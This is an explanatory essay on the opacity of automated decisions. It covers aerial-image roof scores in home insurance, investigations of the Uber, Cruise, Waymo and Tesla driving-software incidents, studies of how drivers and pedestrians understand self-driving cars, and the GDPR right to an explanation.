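Farmers can reply with a geotagged photograph, which a phone app labels with its place and time. A photograph taken weeks later is still good evidence for some questions, such as whether a parcel contains a building. It is much less useful for showing whether a field was mown, because the grass may have grown back by the time the farmer learns of the problem.

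Sentinel data are free to download, so the farmer or an adviser can fairly easily check the image for clouds and recalculate the NDVI. The farmer also sees the result as a colour, and the scheme's conditions are public. The rule that turned the measurements into red is harder to find out. If it is a threshold, the agency could publish it. If it is a trained classifier, even the agency may not be able to tell which part of the time series led to the red result.

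### Roofs and home insurance

American home insurers use images with much finer detail, often taken from aircraft. A single 10-metre Sentinel pixel could cover a small roof, while an aerial photograph can show stains and overhanging branches.

SlashGear's *Insurance Companies Are Using Drone Images To Cancel Customers' Policy Renewals* describes two cases. In Modesto, California, the insurer CSAA decided not to renew Joan Van Kuren's policy because of a "substantial increase in hazards" around the property. CSAA denied using a drone but confirmed that it had used aerial images. In Austin, Texas, Tracy Gartenmann's insurer emailed her the images with a warning to trim the trees within two months or risk losing cover. Gartenmann therefore knew what to fix, while the phrase CSAA used does not identify a specific hazard.

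Insurers often buy both aerial images and an interpretation of them. Nearmap's *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026) describes the company as a supplier of imagery and "AI-derived property analytics". The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (2026) notes that insurers have set premiums using roof scores derived from aerial images.

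The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery* reports that, when homeowners complained, the images often showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic problems, which don't mean that a roof leaks. The department asked insurers to let customers challenge the findings or make repairs before losing cover. Buono (2025), in *Insurance Department Notice*, reports that complaints fell after this request, but the department needed more time to understand its effect.

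By March 2026, regulators in 16 states had issued guidance and eight states were considering laws, according to Shashoua's *State lawmakers to try again on standards*. The rules differ most clearly on how old an image can be. Kentucky requires a date stamp from the past 12 months (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). In Rhode Island, an image that is 15 or more months old can't justify a nonrenewal by itself, according to AAIS's *Rhode Island Issues Bulletin Regarding Aerial Imagery* (2025). Vermont considers images older than 24 months inappropriate in most cases. If a homeowner replaced a worn roof 13 months ago, a 14-month-old image would still show the old one. Kentucky's limit would exclude that image, but Rhode Island's and Vermont's would not. Nearmap, which sells new images, has asked legislators for a tighter age limit in their model law, which would help both the company and homeowners like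 this one.

The Indiana Code (2026) now gives homeowners more ways to respond when aerial images are the sole reason an insurer refuses to renew a policy. The insurer must explain how to request copies of the images, offer an appeal and allow at least 60 days for repairs. If the homeowner proves that the problem is fixed, the insurer must offer renewal unless it has an unrelated reason to refuse. An insurer that also cites another reason for the nonrenewal may avoid these duties.

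California has the opposite gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found in 2025 that insurers had in many cases refused to show homeowners the photographs behind a nonrenewal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that will require insurers to explain nonrenewals in plain language from January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1301*, 2026). If wildfire risk played a part, they must disclose the property's risk score and the characteristics behind it. They must also hand over "all nonaerial imagery" they relied on, but the law gives homeowners no right to see aerial images.

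A separate bill would close that gap by requiring insurers to include the aerial image with the notice and generally barring images more than 180 days old, according to CalMatters' *AB 1559* (2026). The age limit would not apply to images that affected the decision only through an approved wildfire model. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 0, but its last recorded step was a Senate committee vote in June 2026.

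Homeowners are less likely to see the rule that produces a score. ResourcePro's *Michigan Issues New Guidelines for Insurers' Use of Aerial Imagery* reports that Michigan requires insurers to file with the state their underwriting rules that involve aerial imagery, so at least the regulator can examine them. State regulators are also drafting questions for examiners to ask insurers about AI. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) says the draft encourages examiners to request documents supporting the insurer's answers. Even a complete filing might not explain a particular score if a neural network produced it.

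Under Vermont's guidance, streaks alone can't justify a nonrenewal, but a homeowner with a copy of the image can't tell whether streaks lowered the score. The supplier could test this by editing the streaks out of the image and scoring it again, just as researchers remove a cyclist from a recorded drive. An on-site inspector can establish that the roof is sound without knowing how the network works. However, an inspection helps only people who know there is something to dispute. Vermont recommends telling customers when they lose a policy because of an aerial image, but it doesn't extend that advice to higher premiums, so a homeowner could pay more every year because of a roof score without knowing that the score exists.

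## What can investigators reconstruct after a crash or traffic violation?

A crash usually leaves witnesses, damage and a recording. How much investigators can learn about why the car acted as it did depends largely on what data it stored. A detailed log contains the sensor data, the labels and predicted paths that the software computed, and the commands it sent to the steering and brakes.

Investigators can play back such a log and read these values at each moment. They learn more if they also have the exact software version and can rerun it with parts of the scene removed, as in the experiments described earlier. In the two best-documented crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators worked mainly from playback.

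### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

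| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
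| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects with that label usually move. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it treated the woman as stationary again. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would, but she was walking across it. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

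Uber deliberately built in the braking delay because it was worried about false alarms. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second to check the hazard or let the operator act, but it didn't warn the operator during that second. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

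The figures in the log allow a rough estimate of how much that one-second delay raised the speed of impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber also let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the brakes had responded at once within that limit, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The earlier seconds mattered much more, because when the software first detected her, the car was about 350 feet away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

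Investigators could reconstruct this failure because the car's modular design put labels and predicted paths in the log, and because engineers had written the rules for discarding old positions and holding back the brakes. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data and, on request, a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators could check the data on the car's motion against a separate record from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed.

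Investigators can't tell from the log why the classifier produced "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. Uber didn't need to know why to repair the software. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is reasonable evidence that the repair addressed this crash, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew what the software had to handle.

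The operator told the NTSB that she had been interacting with the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no interaction, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

### San Francisco: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

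On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. It moved off again after a twentieth of a second, dragging her about 20 feet. In January 2024, Cruise released two reports it had commissioned: a review of its disclosures by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

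Exponent traces the dragging to a mistake about where the impact occurred. To locate an impact, Cruise's software looked up where it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after this one it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane but kept going because its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

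The woman's body resisted the wheels until one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', and the fault-monitoring software stopped the car. The car's software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them, although one of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Her label also changed repeatedly before the impact, as in Tempe, but here the changes didn't affect what happened afterwards, because Cruise's software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a person. An investigator who looked only for changing labels would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

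Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise, replaying the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and interviewing Cruise's engineers. They could explain the dragging well because it followed from a written collision procedure. The earlier driving depended more on a neural network that predicted how people and vehicles would move. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the network predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car reached her path. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Playback shows what the network predicted but not which features of the scene led to that prediction.

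Koopman and Exponent also draw different conclusions from the same log about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact, but the car sent its command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent emphasises that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, while Koopman emphasises the half-second delay because the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions. Investigators can use the log to calculate when braking would have worked, but people still have to decide whether to compare the car with a human driver or with what its own sensors and brakes made possible.

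### What Cruise first disclosed

Cruise was soon able to reconstruct almost all of this. The first video available was 14 seconds long and ended before the dragging. By 3:45 a.m., an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The full 45-second recording from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system sent no notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

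When Cruise briefed regulators later that day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. At the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody pointed out the dragging at any of the three meetings. NHTSA received the full file about two and a half hours after its meeting.

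Cruise's written reports had the same gap. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after such a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, which left it out. The ten-day report stated that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging only in its third report, on 3 November, after urging from General Motors. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

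Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and bad judgment, and says the evidence does not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. Cruise and General Motors were both clients of the firm. Smith (2024) notes that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors.

The published version of Exponent's analysis has whole pages blacked out as confidential business information, including much of the description of how the software works. It also omits the software version, which the NTSB did print for Uber's software. Tesla hides both the version and the crash narrative in nearly all its federal reports on driver assistance. The narrative in Cruise's reports was readable but ended before the worst part of the crash. No blacked-out passage marked the omission, so only someone with the recording could have noticed it.

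### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This had caused no such trouble until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move. The form's field for the cause is blank, but this explanation appears under the description of the defect.

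Waymo's engineers found the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles with software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It decided on a formal recall in December. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

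The Austin school district reported a twentieth violation, which occurred after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*. Atlanta's schools had counted six. Waymo's recall report lists only 12 citations related to the defect. A violation doesn't always lead to a citation, so the counts measure different things. Waymo may also have attributed some violations to other causes, but outsiders can't check this without its logs.

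NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the best-documented later case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

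The November repair may have worked as Waymo intended in this case, since the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. But it is still unclear whether the software had detected the flashing lights itself and, if so, why a remote answer outweighed them. Investigators could probably answer the first question by checking Waymo's logs for whether the software had labelled the lights and how confidently. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

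NHTSA opened a new investigation, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the incidents.

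That majority shows that the problem continued after the repair, but the repair may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the new investigation came almost a year later. If there were 20 violations before the repair and 30 after, most would have come after it, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6. The rate also depends on the number of cars and the school holidays. Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026 is weaker because that period includes the summer holidays.

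### Repairing a learned behaviour without knowing the cause

A self-driving car may illegally pass school buses because its software makes a wrong prediction, its cameras miss the buses' lights, or a remote assistant misreads the scene. A repair can completely fix one of these faults without stopping the violations. With a recalled brake hose, by contrast, a mechanic can replace the faulty part and inspect the new one.

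According to its recall report, Waymo's repair changed which goal took priority. This is sensible because the car can stay put even if its prediction about the bus is wrong. But the rule works only if the software recognises the bus and its signals. If Waymo left the new prediction method as it was, the same error of wrongly predicting that the car is in the way could also affect its behaviour around other priority vehicles.

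Another approach is to retrain the network on more school-bus scenes. Engineers can measure whether this works without knowing what the network learned, though the new weights may change its behaviour in other situations. They would need 3,000 stops without a violation to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three from the earlier section on crash rates. Even that rate might be too high for a city with thousands of school-bus stops a day.

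The count can stop being useful after the next software update. Waymo's feature for getting out of the way caused no such problem until engineers changed a different part of the software. Rerunning a full set of recorded bus encounters before every release could help the company catch such changes. Even an open-loop test would show whether the new software commanded the car to start moving too early.

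Engineers can also restrict where or when the car drives without understanding the cause. In another recall, Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Similarly, Austin's school district asked Waymo in 2025 to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo would have lost a large part of the day's business, but the restriction would have protected children at bus stops during those hours whatever the cause turned out to be.

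### Benavides v. Tesla: getting hold of the record

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all faced regulators or federal investigators. People who sue a manufacturer have to obtain the evidence through the court, and US law bars them from using NTSB reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

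Much of the dispute over evidence was about whether the car's detailed record of the crash still existed. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have the data, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later acknowledged that a copy had been on its own servers, but denied hiding it deliberately. Recovering the data required access to the chip and the skill to decode it, but did not require interpreting a neural network.

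In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Claims Journal (2026). Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the jury ordered the company to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by defence lawyers, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

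Assigning blame didn't require a full account of how the network processed the scene, as was also the case after Joshua Brown's death in 2016. Electrek argues that the verdict matters because jurors saw internal evidence and could weigh how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending before the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief urging the court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber argues that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

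### Opacity or secrecy?

One way to tell technical opacity from secrecy is to ask whether a competent outsider with a complete log could explain the crash or violation.

| Case | Useful records | Who held them | What remained unclear, or unclear for too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Labels, predicted paths, commands and video | Uber, with some data in Volvo's modules | Why the classifier kept changing the label |
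| San Francisco | Camera, tracking, planning and wheel data | Cruise | The dragging, which Cruise did not point out to regulators |
| School buses | Car logs, exchanges with remote assistants and bus-camera video | Waymo and the school districts | What caused the violations after the repair |
| Key Largo | The car's record of the crash | Tesla, with a recoverable copy in the wreck | The record itself, until the plaintiffs recovered it |

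In San Francisco and Key Largo, access to the records would have immediately supplied most of the missing information. In Tempe, a small technical gap remains because even the full log doesn't explain the classifier's labels. It isn't yet clear whether the school-bus cases are a problem of access or a technical one. Waymo may already know why its cars kept passing buses and have told only the regulators, or its engineers may still be looking for the cause.

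None of these cars ran a purely end-to-end model. Investigators could read "bicycle" and "side impact" because the software had stages that produced those labels. If a car stored only images, unlabeled numbers and a trajectory, the log would show that the car moved off but not what the software had mistaken the situation for, so investigators would also need the software itself.

Records outside the company's control mattered in several of these cases. Volvo's modules confirmed Uber's data, and the chip in the wreck contradicted what Tesla had said about its own records. The bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging in San Francisco from another government agency, not from Cruise.

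## How well do drivers, passengers and pedestrians understand the machine?

Investigators can study a car's log for months, but a pedestrian waiting to cross has only a second or two to judge the car from outside. That is often enough with a human driver, because the pedestrian can see the driver look up and slow down, and conclude that it's safe to step out.

In *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Surden and Williams argue that people avoid a great deal of harm on the road by using what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to estimate what others are thinking and will do next by extrapolating from one's own mind. Older machines were rarely hard to predict, because people steered the ones that could go almost anywhere, such as cars, and computers controlled only ones that could move very little, such as lifts. A self-driving car moves freely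 with no human mind in control, so its movements may be hard to predict even if it drives safely.

Cautious driving can cause harm when other road users don't expect it. Braking is usually the careful choice, but when Zoox's cars braked, motorcyclists hit them from behind and were hurt.

People can probably learn more than the argument implies. Pedestrians also judge cars by speed and distance, which requires no theory about a driver's mind, and someone who meets robotaxis every day may learn how early they brake. That knowledge can become outdated after a software update, though, and is least useful where no traffic light or crosswalk settles who goes first.

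### Predicting the car and knowing how it works

People can predict what a lift will do without knowing how its motor works. Similarly, a pedestrian needs to know only whether a car will stop and which way it will go, and has no time for an explanation of its neural network. A passenger in a driverless car needs to know what the car is about to do and whether an unexpected stop is a fault. The driver of a level 2 car has a harder job, because they have to predict when the software will fail, including in situations they have never met. Knowing what the software responds to helps them do this.

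*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a real car. The researchers replaced the last layer of the car's planner with a layer of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and made the planner rank its candidate paths by the concept scores alone. A screen showed the scores to the driver. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the reason. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stops, although there was no vehicle ahead. The driver's theory predicted the stops correctly while the cone was there, but when the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped in the same place.

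The team then showed videos of three such events to 120 people online and asked them to rate their agreement with the driver's mistaken theory from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 3.37 among people who received the concept explanation and 5.46 among those who received a generic statement about the car's training. The concept explanations made people doubt a false theory, but the team didn't ask them to predict what the car would do next. The labels were also unreliable, as only 23% of positive detections were correct on average across the concepts. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" can therefore make the car brake even if the planner hasn't detected anything like a vehicle.

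### The theories drivers make up

Ordinary drivers have no such scores, so they work out their own explanations. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Yehuda Perry and Tawfiq Ammari interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had driven their cars for at least six months. Thirteen were men, and twelve drove Teslas. The researchers coded the transcripts for what they call *folk theories*, informal explanations people build from experience instead of technical knowledge.

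Many of the theories were about what the car could "see". One driver said it tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Another thought that busy streets overloaded it. A third, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought it stopped working when it had too little to sense. One owner's car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Another owner believed the car would avoid only things that looked like cones.

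Drivers acted on these theories, often by taking sensible precautions that work even if the theory is wrong. They switched the system off near crowds, took over at complicated junctions and grabbed the wheel where the painted lines at a construction site ran under a concrete barrier.

A wrong theory is more dangerous when it affects where a driver relaxes. The idea that the system gets overloaded is probably wrong for a network like the one-camera planner described earlier, which does the same amount of arithmetic for an empty street as for a crowded one. A driver who believes in overload may pay less attention on a quiet road, where a single unfamiliar object could cause a failure. One driver felt able to "sing and dance and eat dinner" on the highway, as long as he held the wheel and watched the road. But many Tesla owners have complained of phantom braking on highways. The same driver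 could explain it only as a possible optical illusion, and another suspected the shadows of overpasses.

The owners had few ways to check their theories. Only one described using a button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. His car later handled a gravel road better, but he couldn't tell whether his recordings were the reason. None of the 16 knew whether other owners had the same problems. Perry and Ammari didn't compare the theories with the cars' software, so the interviews show how drivers reason but not how often they are wrong.

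### Explanations that raise trust

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display can correct such theories, using 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver went through six "silent failures", in which the car missed a hazard and gave no warning. A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. The others saw the car's planned path, coloured boxes around the objects it had detected, or both. During a failure, the path ran into the hazard, the box around the hazard was missing, or both.

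After each event, the drivers rated their trust in the car (the average was 45.7, and scores ran from 0 to 91) and their awareness of the situation (5.2 on average, with a maximum of 7). The table compares each display with no display:

| What drivers saw | Trust | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around objects | No significant change | +0.61 |
| Planned path | +15.5 | No significant change |
| Both | +20.8 | No significant change |

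Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, with no significant difference between types of display. Showing the path made people trust a car that kept failing, but did not clearly make them take over more often. With 12 drivers per display, however, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the displays may have made takeovers somewhat more or less frequent.

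Awareness did predict successful takeovers, and a second analysis suggested that all three displays helped indirectly by raising it. But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may well have remembered being more alert than they were.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Their 29 participants each took three simulated drives, with no display, with speed and navigation only, or with a planned path and sensor views as well. The displays changed how useful people found the system, although the paper is inconsistent about which one they rated highest. The displays made no significant difference to how often, how long or how hard people braked, and more than half of the participants never braked.

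Extra trust can make drivers less watchful. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) report in *How Can I Trust You?* that drivers' trust dropped immediately after the automation failed and then recovered fully. That recovery is reasonable if the failure was a rare fault, but not if the automation will fail the same way at the next similar junction.

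Explanations can also affect how people judge the driving. The thesis *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study of 232 people, who rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. A fluent explanation might also make poor driving look better, but that would need a separate test.

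More information doesn't always raise trust. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, found that the amount of information on a car's display affected the trust and comfort of 206 online participants. The participants looked at still images, so the study couldn't test whether they would have taken over in time. The paper also summarises an older simulator experiment in which the car announced its automatic braking. Drivers drove poorly when they heard only "The car is braking" and better when they heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also felt worse about it.

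The most positive recent result comes from an interface that drivers can talk to. *ELI* (Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary takeover requests in a simulator with 28 participants. With the talking interface, the car left its lane less often and kept larger safety margins, and participants reported understanding the car's state better. But drivers could also propose manoeuvres and object to the car's plans, so the improvement may have come from that involvement and not from the interface's explanations.

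### Signals to pedestrians

Pedestrians can't see the dashboard, so researchers have tried putting signals, called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), on the outside of the car. People generally like them. In *eHMI for All* (2026), about 40 people in virtual reality took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. Signals raised their average trust from 2.97 to 3.72 and their rating of how understandable the car was from 3.11 to 3.93. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 84% of respondents found the car's intention easier to understand with a signal, and 75% trusted the car more. Both sets of figures are people's own ratings, which don't show whether they predicted the car's movements correctly.

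An accurate signal from one car can mislead a pedestrian about another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street with no traffic lights. Some cars displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), and others described their own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving"). Pedestrians misjudged the crossing mainly when a car in another lane signalled that it was giving way but the car they had to deal with was not giving way. "Walk" and "Stop" caused more of these mistakes, presumably because "Walk" seems to apply to the whole road, whereas "Braking" describes one car. But "Braking" and "Driving" took more mental effort and distracted people more. The participants were aged 20 to 28, and 78% worked or did research in transport. Children and older people might make more mistakes.

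Displaying the software's confidence has a similar problem. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), an experiment with about 26 people, pedestrians trusted a car more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, twelve said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, meaning that a car that displays 90% in 1,000 encounters is right in about 900 of them. A pedestrian who meets the car once cannot check this.

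### What the screen leaves out

Many cars show their surroundings on a screen for the people inside. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Tesla's screen shows the road, nearby vehicles and the car's planned path. A driver who sees a cyclist on such a screen will naturally assume that the car is taking the cyclist into account.

In an end-to-end model, the drawing on the screen may be a side-branch output, like the depth map described earlier, so a cyclist can appear in it without affecting the car's path. Outsiders can't tell how closely Tesla's drawing matches what its planner uses.

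The drawing can mislead even when the planner receives a list of objects. When Kenny and colleagues tested their car with a cyclist, separate, hand-written safety rules stopped it safely every time. The perception software had detected the cyclist, and the dashboard map showed its detections, so the map would have looked right. But the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists, ignored this one and chose paths that would have led to a collision. The only warning on the dashboard was the planner's score for "close to cyclist", which stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and began engaging the system at lower speeds.

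The boxes in Wang and colleagues' simulator didn't have this problem. The researchers recorded the drives and added the boxes themselves, so a missing box always meant that the simulated car had missed the object. In a real car, a missing box may not mean that, so boxes may help drivers less. The drawn path is a better guide to the next few seconds because it comes from the planner. But it doesn't show why the planner chose it, and the planner may replace it a moment later.

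### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that this holds machines to a standard people don't meet. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. A driver who says "I braked because of the cyclist" may be just as wrong about the cause, and the same explanation generated by a car may be wrong too.

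The objection counts against demanding a perfect account of every decision, but it weakens Surden and Williams's argument much less. Pedestrians rarely hear a driver's reasons. They predict drivers well because they have similar eyes, habits and fears, even if drivers are poor at explaining themselves. Giving human-sounding reasons doesn't make a car fail in the ways a human does.

The usual reply is that people can be questioned and held responsible. The operator in the Tempe crash gave an unreliable account, but investigators could check it against the records, and she could answer for her conduct.

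Anyone with a self-driving car's software and recordings can test what influenced its decision by rerunning the software on edited recordings, for example with a cyclist removed. In this respect a car is easier to examine than a human driver, whose decision nobody can replay. But pedestrians and passengers have neither the recordings nor the software. Responsibility has to fall on people and companies, because punishing the car would achieve nothing. A company can be held responsible for releasing the software, choosing to display a "Walk" sign, or showing passengers a cyclist that the planner ignores, even if none of its engineers can explain how the network reached a particular decision.

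## What explanation or evidence can an affected person demand?

Suppose a driverless car turns right across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg. The cyclist wants to know why the car didn't wait, and wants compensation. The company that runs the car has the recording and the software, while the cyclist has a damaged bicycle and perhaps a witness. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States deal with this imbalance quite differently.

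### Is a turn a "decision" about the cyclist?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union established what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency claimed trade secrecy and said only that it had given certain data about the customer equal weight. The score it sent indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

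The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is complicated. The court said that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

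This standard would suit driving networks quite well. A counterfactual edit could support a statement to the cyclist such as "the car would have waited if a parked van had not hidden you", and an expert with the recording and the software could check it. Giving the cyclist the network's weights would explain nothing. The words "actually applied" also seem to require that an explanation be faithful, not just plausible.

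But the cyclist has this right only if the turn was a "decision" under Article 22. It arguably was. Nobody was driving, so the processing was fully automated, and a broken leg is a significant effect. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's "location or movements", which is roughly what the car does when it estimates a cyclist's path. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily.

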